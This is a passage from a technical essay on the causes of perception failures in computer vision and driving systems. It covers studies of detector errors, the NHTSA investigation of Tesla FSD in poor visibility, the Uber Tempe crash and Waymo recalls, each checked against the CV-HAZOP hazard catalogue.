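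To check whether such results hold outside simulation, the team recreated rendered scenes in a real room, half of which the network had gotten wrong, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either correct on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. These experiments measure how much a change reduces accuracy, but not the share of everyday errors due to light or pose. Estimating that share would also require knowing how often each condition occurs, alone and in combination. 3DB can simulate the time of day, but the case studies don't measure its effect.

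Image editing allows similar tests on newer models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes one essential part of an object from a photograph, such as a drain hole, and vision-language models often still report the part as visible. The detector OWLv2, however, found the part in only about 70% of the unedited photographs, even with a low confidence threshold, so its errors on the edited ones provide little evidence about the effect of the edit.

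### Where a detector loses an object

A tester can also look for the step at which the network loses an object. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, did this for two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both start with many candidate boxes, adjust their edges, classify their contents and discard any box that overlaps one with higher confidence.

For each missed object, the team checked whether any adjusted box overlapped it by at least half. If one did, the error came later, and the class scores showed how the object was lost. If none did, the team checked whether a candidate box had fitted before the adjustment. The table compares COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with ExDark, a collection taken in low light. It gives the share of missed objects in per cent:

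| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, COCO | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted | 20.0 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| The adjustment moved the box away | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The classifier chose "background" | 58.2 | 54.0 | 77.9 | 66.9 |
| The classifier chose another category | 12.2 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 20.4 |
| A worse box had higher confidence | 7.1 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 12.7 |

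The last three rows are failures of the classifier, which add up to 77.5% and 94% of the misses on COCO. The classifier accounts for an even larger share in the dark images. Its errors are not the only learned ones, because every stage after the camera uses learned weights, and darkness can cause errors at any of them. The table shows the stage at which the network lost each object, not which property of the image was responsible, so it doesn't attribute any error to an optical cause.

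The two detectors missed 28% and 30% of the objects in ExDark, about the same share as in COCO. ExDark has 12 categories and COCO has 80, so the similar rates don't show that darkness is harmless. On a robot's pictures of objects from unusual angles, the detectors missed 38% and 49%, mostly by confusing one category with another. Miller and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such views in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such views.

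### Mistakes that were not mistakes

Some errors have no cause in the image because the label is wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a very large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. In 298 cases, the network was right, the answer was unclear or the official label was faulty.

The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories. In 64%, the network confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In 14%, the object belonged to no listed category but resembled one, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster. Another 14% seemed to come from misleading surroundings, and 8% involved unusual examples of a category. None of the four categories concerns light, lens or sensor, so the panel's sorting could not attribute a mistake to an optical cause. If poor light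 made two breeds harder to tell apart, the mistake would still count as a confusion of similar things.

The network labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. This makes it likely that the network used a shortcut, though only a photograph of the same hammer in another position or place would test that. The review also shows how much a comparison with human performance depends on which person is tested. The best labeller scored 97.4% and the network 97.8%, but on objects alone, excluding animals and other organisms, the labeller scored 99.0% and the network 98.1%.

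*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) replaces the expert panel with software and finds that the share of severe errors falls as accuracy rises. Faulty labels remain a problem in newer work. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examines 12,139 apparent failures of a system that pairs a language model with an open-vocabulary detector. An estimated 73% were correct detections of objects that COCO's annotators had not marked, and about 9% were clear failures.

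### An invented example with two causes

In an invented example, a detector misses 200 pedestrians, all of them poorly lit and in odd poses. A tester has software that can perfectly relight a pedestrian, give them a normal pose, or do both. The detector finds 50 of the 200 after relighting alone, 40 after the pose change alone, and 160 after both changes.

Together, the two single changes recover at most 90 different people. At least 70 of the 160 therefore needed both changes. If neither change ever undoes a recovery made by the other, the tester can also work out the largest possible number. The 40 people recovered by a normal pose might all be among the 50 recovered by relighting, in which case 110 needed both. The full range of possibilities is:

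| Recovered by | What caused the miss | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting, but not a normal pose | Darkness was enough | 10 to 50 |
| A normal pose, but not relighting | The pose was enough | 0 to 40 |
| Either change alone | Only the combination was enough | 0 to 40 |
| Only both changes together | Darkness and the pose were each enough | 70 to 110 |
| Neither change, nor both | Something else was enough | 40 |

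For the people in the fourth row, the darkness and the odd pose were each enough to make the detector miss them. It would still have missed them if only one had been removed, so testing each factor this way would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

The 160 recoveries can't be divided into a share for darkness and a share for pose, because the split depends on which one the tester changes first. If the tester relights first, 50 recoveries are attributed to relighting and 110 to pose. If the tester changes the pose first, 120 are attributed to relighting and 40 to pose. Averaging the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, gives 85 for relighting and 75 for pose. These averages add up to 160, but they come from a rule for dividing credit, and there is no specific group of 85 pedestrians who were missed because of darkness.

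A larger size usually helped ResNet-18 recognise the orange but failed in one setting, so in practice a second change can undo what the first achieved. If that happened here, at least 70 people still needed both changes, but the upper limits in the table no longer hold.

### What "optical" and "learned" can mean

Recent tools for analysing errors often allow an error to have several causes. *Diagnosis of Human Object Interaction Detectors for Real World Educational Applications* (2026) lists blur, occlusion and other conditions in non-exclusive columns, because several may contribute to one failure. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) has a separate "ambiguous" category for pedestrians hidden by both objects and other people. In *VISLIX* (2025), software writes a "primary reason" for each group of errors, but one such reason for missed people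 combines obstructing furniture, a low viewpoint and dim light.

Errors can be classified by what would correct them. An error is optical if changing the light, medium, surface, lens or sensor would correct it without changing the network, and learned if changing the training or the model would correct it without changing the image. Many errors are both. For example, retraining helped the ResNet-50 with glass blur, and sharper images would have helped too. Missing a pedestrian in an overexposed patch of sky is only an optical error, while calling the person with the handcart a cyclist is, for practical purposes, only a learned error.

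Under this definition, the percentages of errors classed as "optical" and "learned" may add up to more than 100, and retraining the network can change them. An investigator can still record which changes they tried and which corrected the error.

The third row of the invented table is the most troublesome for someone testing from CV-HAZOP. In that row, the detector missed up to 40 pedestrians only because darkness and an odd pose occurred together. It would find all of them if an analyst tested one catalogue entry at a time, photographing ordinary poses at night and odd poses by day.

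## Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Most of the failures described so far happened on test images, but glare, fog and dust have also preceded crashes on American roads in Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The US investigation of these crashes now centres on FSD's failure to detect how badly its cameras' view was degraded and to warn the driver in time. The CV-HAZOP catalogue covers glare, fog and dust thoroughly, but this failure is harder to find in it.

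### From four crashes to nine

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Green Car Reports.

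On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, with one death and one injury, and six more recent crashes that may be related.

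The description of the suspected defect also narrowed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, it was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could apply to any mistake FSD makes in fog. In 2026, it was a failure to detect that visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA counts only visibility conditions that the car cannot overcome by itself. In a footnote to its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it explains that wipers can handle ordinary rain and headlights can handle ordinary darkness.

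### What the warning function has to do

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. For this change, it developed a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

The detector's design is not public. In July 2026, NHTSA asked about two versions, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asked for the size of the training set, the number of examples that showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the detector missed a bad condition or raised a false alarm. These questions suggest the detector is itself a trained classifier. If so, it can fail on a dust cloud that looks unlike those in its training data, just as a recognition network can fail on an unusual lorry.

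Fog shows why the timing is difficult. In the usual model of uniform fog, the contrast between a car and its surroundings falls with distance:

C(d) = C(0) × e^(−βd)

Here C(0) is the contrast without fog, d the distance in metres and β the density of the fog. With β = 0.03, 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres and 5% at 100 metres. If the cameras can pick out a stopped car at 60 metres, a Tesla on FSD travelling at 90 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 2.4 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 82 metres to stop. An alert that comes when the stopped car appears is therefore too late, so the detector has to respond to the fog itself, before the network has missed anything.

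Making the detector more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is bad in 10 of 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches nine of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the 990 good minutes. It produces about 50 false alarms and nine correct ones, and drivers may learn to ignore it. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether this had made the detector miss more real cases.

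The alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affected drivers. NHTSA has not stated whether any of the nine crashes happened after the changes.

### Findings and suspicions

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In its summary closing the first phase, NHTSA says that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Pedestrians were also at risk, since the fatal crash killed one.

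These findings describe a recognition failure together with a missing or late warning. They don't establish that a timely warning would have prevented any particular crash, because that depends on how much time the driver had and whether the driver was watching the road.

NHTSA's other statements are suspicions. The agency has "concerns" that the detector fails both in its original form and after Tesla's update. It thinks drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also has not decided whether the six recent crashes belong with the nine.

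Tesla began to develop the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes, and it suggests that Tesla found no likely effect in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

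The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during some periods. Seven of the nine incidents have numbers under a federal order that requires companies to report such crashes, and NHTSA lists the other two as coming from the manufacturer. When the new phase opened, NHTSA had no separate complaint reports on file for it. The count therefore depends heavily on Tesla's records, and outsiders can check little of it. Hill and Parkinson point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal files, though the crashes they write about need not involve poor visibility.

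A crash rate also can't be estimated from the nine crashes without knowing how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for the total miles in each driving mode, but those totals would not show how many were driven in these conditions.

### Tesla's claim about glare

Axios (2024) reported that Tesla did not respond to a request for comment when the investigation opened. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system.

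NHTSA's summary of Tesla's statement does not explain the method. One plausible reading is that the network receives the sensor's raw numbers instead of a processed picture. Suppose each sensor cell can record values from 0 to 4,095, and the processing turns everything above 2,000 into the same white. Two cells with values of 2,500 and 3,500 then look identical in the picture, although their raw numbers differ. A network that reads the raw numbers could still find the outline of a car there. It could not if both cells had reached 4,095, because the sensor would have recorded no difference between them.

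On this reading, the method could considerably reduce the harm from glare, but "eliminates" is too strong when the sun saturates the sensor. The claim also covers only glare. Raw numbers may preserve faint contrast in fog slightly better, but they cannot restore light that dust has blocked.

Elon Musk has also argued against adding other sensors to Teslas. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-generated from the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), he believes that conflicting readings from several sensors confuse a system and create more risk than a single kind of sensor does. The argument has some merit, since software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. But fog droplets scatter radar waves much less than visible light, so a radar can still detect a car when the cameras cannot.

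### The letter of July 2026

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about many of these points. The agency requested a technical description of photon counting, all tests of it in poor visibility, and a list of the hardware and software versions that use it. For every relevant crash, Tesla must state whether the car had the feature and whether it would have improved detection.

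In the letter, NHTSA also requests emails, meeting notes and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Its contents are not public, and its title is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Several of NHTSA's questions would let engineers measure the warning function directly. The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it first appears, to issue an alert after recognising it, and to switch off after the alert. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

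Another request quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These statements matter for the warning function because drivers who believe them have less reason to take over when fog appears.

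Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. No reply or recall appears to have become public by early December, and 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open on 5 December.

### Glare, fog and dust in the catalogue

The entries of CV-HAZOP have numbers, so anyone can check whether the list contains a given hazard. These entries in *CV-HAZOP Checklist* match the conditions in the investigation most closely:

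| Condition | Entry | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 45 | A light source is in front of the camera | Parts of the image are overexposed |
| Glare | 46–48 | The same | Reflections in the lens, false rays, blooming |
| Glare | 127 | Strong and weak light sources occur together | The light may exceed the sensor's range |
| Fog | 183 | The medium is thicker than expected | Contrast falls and matching fails |
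| Fog | 194 | Transparency falls with distance | Distant objects are too faint to detect |
| Fog | 254 | Particles are about as large as the wavelength of light | Scattering hampers vision |
| Dust | 240 | The medium holds more particles than expected | Object recognition is severely reduced |
| Dust | 267 | Particles are very close to the camera | They hide objects in the scene |
| Dust | 271 | Particles move faster than expected | Their blur obscures parts of the scene |

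Zendel and colleagues published their catalogue in 2015, six years before Tesla began to remove radar. Entry 194 almost exactly describes a car that disappears in fog, and entry 45 describes a car in front of a low sun. Carmakers could have learned from the catalogue, without waiting for a crash, that these conditions are dangerous for cameras.

All the results in the table concern the image or the recognition of objects. None describes a system that continues to operate as if its view were clear. Some other entries come closer. Entry 252 covers different kinds of particles occurring together, so that the algorithm does not detect the cause of the disturbance. Entry 239 covers cases where it is impossible to tell whether the air contains particles. In entry 1363, wrong probabilities lead to incorrect confidence, and in entry 1449, corrupted memory leads to an overestimate of how certain a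 result is. An analyst could combine these into "fog is present and the system doesn't detect it", but the entries on fog would not help them make the connection.

The model behind the catalogue makes that connection less likely. It covers only the path of light from the lamp to the algorithm, so it doesn't include a driver who has to receive a warning. The guidewords would work well on a warning. If the design intent is to alert the driver early enough to take over, "no" gives a missing alert, "after" gives one that comes immediately before the crash, and "less" gives one that is too easy to overlook. The team could have found the hazard with this method if it had included the warning in its description of the system.

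### Two failures, two sets of answers

For the vehicles that FSD lost or never detected, the answer to the first of the three questions is yes, because the light or air was abnormal. The second cannot be answered from the published documents. NHTSA has asked for the camera footage, which would show whether a person could still see the vehicle ahead. If Tesla's claim about photon counting is right, the sensor's raw data sometimes contained information that the processing discarded. The answer to the third question is yes, because a tester following any of entries 45, 194 and 240 would record the right kind of scene.

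A person who looks at a picture of dense fog may be unable to find the car in it, but can see at once that the picture shows fog. Similarly, in many of the cases where the system gave no warning, the camera images probably contained enough information for it to detect poor visibility, even if they didn't contain enough to detect the object.

The third answer for the warning is "partly". A tester who follows the catalogue would drive towards a low sun and note whether the system detects the car ahead. That drive would expose the missing alert only if the tester also recorded when the alert came.

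## The Tempe crash and Waymo's closed-lane recalls

The Teslas in NHTSA's investigation had glare, fog or dust in front of their cameras. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman by radar 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Since then, Waymo's robotaxis have driven into closed freeway lanes, into flood water and past stopped school buses, and in some of these cases the car had also detected the hazard. A catalogue of visual hazards can only help with errors in seeing, so it matters which step failed in each case, but public records often don't show this.

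### A woman pushing a bicycle

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crossing. The road was dry and street-lit. A Volvo with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group approached at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

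The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

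The car carried a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things. One was the *goal* it attached to the label, such as following the lane in the case of a vehicle. The other was the *tracking history*, the positions where it had detected the object before. This is what the system recorded about the woman:

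| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
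| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Finds that it can no longer steer around it, and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

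### Sensing, classification, prediction and design

Sensing largely worked. The system reported no sensor fault, and it tracked the woman from the first detection to the crash.

The system never used the label "pedestrian", so its classification was wrong throughout. The NTSB gives two explanations that don't quite agree. Its account of the data attributes the failure to the lack of a crossing, because Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers. Its analysis says the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign a goal to those away from crossings. The second explanation fits the software better, because Uber had a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crossings, which would have been pointless if the system could not label them. The wrong labels therefore remain unexplained. The case closely resembles the earlier invented example of a person with a handcart whom a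 network labels "cyclist".

The wrong labels did harm by disrupting the prediction of the woman's path. A system needs at least two positions to work out that someone is crossing. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres to the side of the car's path and was 5.7 metres away half a second earlier. The pedestrian is moving sideways at 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 metres per second, and will reach the car's path in about 3.6 seconds. Uber's software ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed. With only one position left, it could not calculate a speed, and it usually treated the woman as a new, stationary object.

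The lost history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the system had about a second of history, yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane while she was walking across it. The system apparently gave more weight to the goal attached to the label than to her measured movement. The correct label might not have helped at once either, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict their crossing only from the speed it measured while the label stayed "pedestrian".

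Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that decision-making software has to treat the perceived world as the truth because it has nothing else to check against. They cite Tempe as a case where misclassification contributed to a wrong prediction. But the Tempe system could have checked its classification against the woman's earlier positions, which were inconsistent with a stationary object. Uber had designed the software to disregard those positions.

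The design also limited what the car could do once it recognised the danger. Uber allowed the system to brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and to increase the braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up. From 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is

25.7 m while braking builds up + 16.3 m at full braking = 42 m

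The car covered 42 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction at any time in the first 3.5 seconds after the radar detection would have let it stop within Uber's own limits. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to do so. The software then suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had intended as protection against false alarms. Even after that second, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe.

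Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results could have been worse.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In a simulation that Uber ran for the NTSB, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes. The simulation can't show which change would have saved her. It also doesn't test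 whether keeping the history alone would have been enough, because the new software labelled her correctly.

### What the cameras recorded

The car's forward camera first shows the woman about two seconds before the impact. Her white shoes appear first, then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. She wore a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors on its sides. A person relying only on this video would have had barely enough time to stop the car.

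NTSB investigators who visited the street at the same time of night found much better visibility than the video shows, and the agency estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to avoid the crash. Darkness did hide her from the camera for more than three seconds after the radar had detected her. But radar and lidar had already compensated for this optical hazard when the software mishandled their detections.

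### Ramp signs and cones

Waymo's filings contain no such timeline. When the company recalls its driving system, it updates the software or restricts where its cars may drive, since it owns all the cars. It also has to describe the defect on a standard form, and NHTSA publishes the completed form.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on 2 July, describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction.

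The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* mentions flashing lights as well as signs and cones. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who thought it became confused as several lanes merged. A passenger can describe how the car moved but not what the software had detected.

According to Waymo, the system in the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. An invented rule shows why these two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a car has a hazard ahead in its own lane and can move into a lane that may be closed. It moves if

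p × C(zone) < C(hazard)

where p is the probability that the lane is closed, as the car estimates it, and the two C's are the costs its planner assigns to entering a construction zone and to staying behind the hazard. Let the hazard cost 4 and the zone 10. A car that overlooks the cones and estimates p at 0.2 moves over, because 2 is less than 4. Now suppose the car recognises the closure, with p at 0.9, but its planner gives the zone a cost of only 3. It moves over again, because 2.7 is less than 4. A third car could make both errors. All three drive between the cones in the same way. To separate them, an investigator would need the logged values of both p and the cost given to the zone. Waymo's real planner is surely more complicated, but the difficulty is the same.

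The remedy doesn't show which possible cause was responsible either, because Waymo corrected both. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones, the screening for planned closures and the help that remote staff can give. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

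The wording for Phoenix more clearly suggests a recognition failure. Even there, "did not recognize" could mean that the network missed the sign, that it misread it, or that it read it correctly but the system failed to connect it with the ramp. Since the closures were planned, an up-to-date map could also have kept the cars away even if no camera read the sign.

### Closed lanes again in November

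The problem continued after the June update. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes (26E086), covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the company lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury.

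The last three incidents followed a software update on 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes that update's purpose as to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which sounds more like keeping cars away from closures than teaching them to recognise one. If so, the three incidents show that cars still reached and entered closed lanes, but are weak evidence of whether recognition had improved. The eight earlier incidents are better evidence against the June remedy, which did aim at recognition. But nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether the June update reduced the rate of incidents without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

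Wilkins also quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links to the recall filing, so it is unclear who wrote it. The "and" implicates recognition more firmly than the "and/or" used in June, but the phrase doesn't specify whether a car failed to detect the cones or detected them and misjudged which lane they closed.

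The DMV had banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026), the DMV said the Highway 101 entries happened on 5 November, but the group of three in the recall dates from 9 November. Either there were two groups or one of the dates is wrong. The difference matters because entries on 5 November would predate the update.

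Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all its markets, the second such halt in California in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns people who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. If the software discarded the officer's instruction when the officer was out of view, it failed to carry earlier information forward, as in the Tempe crash. The published account doesn't establish this, and the software may instead have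 retained the instruction but given it too little weight.

### Flood water and school buses

Another Waymo recall involves a mistake that could easily be wrongly blamed on perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". An observer might have thought it had mistaken the water for wet asphalt. The recall covers 3,791 systems, which on faster roads might slow down for such water without stopping.

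Perception may still have contributed. Muddy water 10 centimetres deep can look the same as water half a metre deep, so a camera image may not show the depth. But the car had detected the danger, and a cautious planner would have stopped the car because the depth was unknown. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA asked for an amended report with the final remedy.

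Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 covers 3,067 systems. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for such buses and then set off again too early. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

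The car had therefore responded correctly to the bus at first. The error came from a wrong prediction and a wrong priority. The old feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions. In November 2025, it installed software that no longer prioritises making way over waiting for a school bus.

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it. Some of the later cases could have another cause, such as a failure to detect the flashing lights. The filing is good evidence about the mechanism Waymo found in 2025, but not about the cause of every school bus violation.

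### What the records count

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty on all three forms. It explained the cause under another heading in the school-bus report, but for the construction zones it gave only the "and/or" wording. NHTSA's classification is no more specific, since its single code for self-driving software covers both recognition and planning.

Crash statistics can hide the cause in a similar way. Uber gave the NTSB records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which its test cars were driving themselves:

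| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged the stopped test car | 2 |

These categories describe who hit whom, so they don't show whether perception played a part. Molloy and McDermid point out that a car can be hit from behind after braking for an obstacle that isn't there, so some of the 25 rear-end collisions may have begun with a false detection. The test car hit something itself in two of the 37 incidents. In one, it struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. The network may have failed to recognise the bollard because of its odd shape, or the planner may have misjudged the gap. In the other, a person was driving at the moment of impact, because the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into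 a parked car.

To sort such incidents by perception cause, an investigator needs to know, for each one, whether a sensor detected the object, how the system labeled it, what path the system predicted for it, and what the planner did with that prediction. The NTSB published all of this for Tempe, but it needed the manufacturer's full data and an investigation of about 20 months. That may be why such detail is rare for incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

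### The three questions

The table gives the best available answer for each event. "Unknown" means that the published accounts don't settle the question.

| Event | Did light, medium, surfaces, optics or sensor depart from normal? | Did the recorded image hold what a person needs? | Would the catalogue have led to a revealing test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, for the cameras | Only in the last two seconds | Partly |
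| Phoenix ramp signs | Unknown | Probably | Partly |
| Bay Area cones | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Hidden traffic officer | No | Not while the officer was hidden | Yes, for the hidden officer |
| Flooded road | Yes | Yes for the water, perhaps not for its depth | Partly |
| School buses | Nothing suggests it | Almost certainly | No |

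For Tempe, a tester using the catalogue would have gone out at night with someone in dark clothes, and the guideword "as well as" might have prompted the tester to add the bicycle. This test could have exposed the fault, but only if the tester had the person walk across the road and recorded the predicted path. Photographs would have shown a dim figure and perhaps a wrong label. Researchers later proposed guidewords for learned perception that cover changing labels. Uber hardly needed a catalogue to think of the scene, since its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

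The answer for the ramp signs is "partly" because the entry on incomplete models could prompt a tester to check whether the system recognises every kind of closure sign. For the cones, the third answer depends on which part of the "and/or" applies. If the cars overlooked the cones, the same entry might have helped. If they recognised the closure but gave it too little priority, a test of recognition would not have revealed the problem.

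The flooded road is the most direct example of this. A tester using Zendel and colleagues' method would readily think of water on the road, but would have recorded a pass if they checked only whether the system detected it. In the school bus case, the tester would also have had to keep watching after the car stopped.

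## Triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and levels of corner cases

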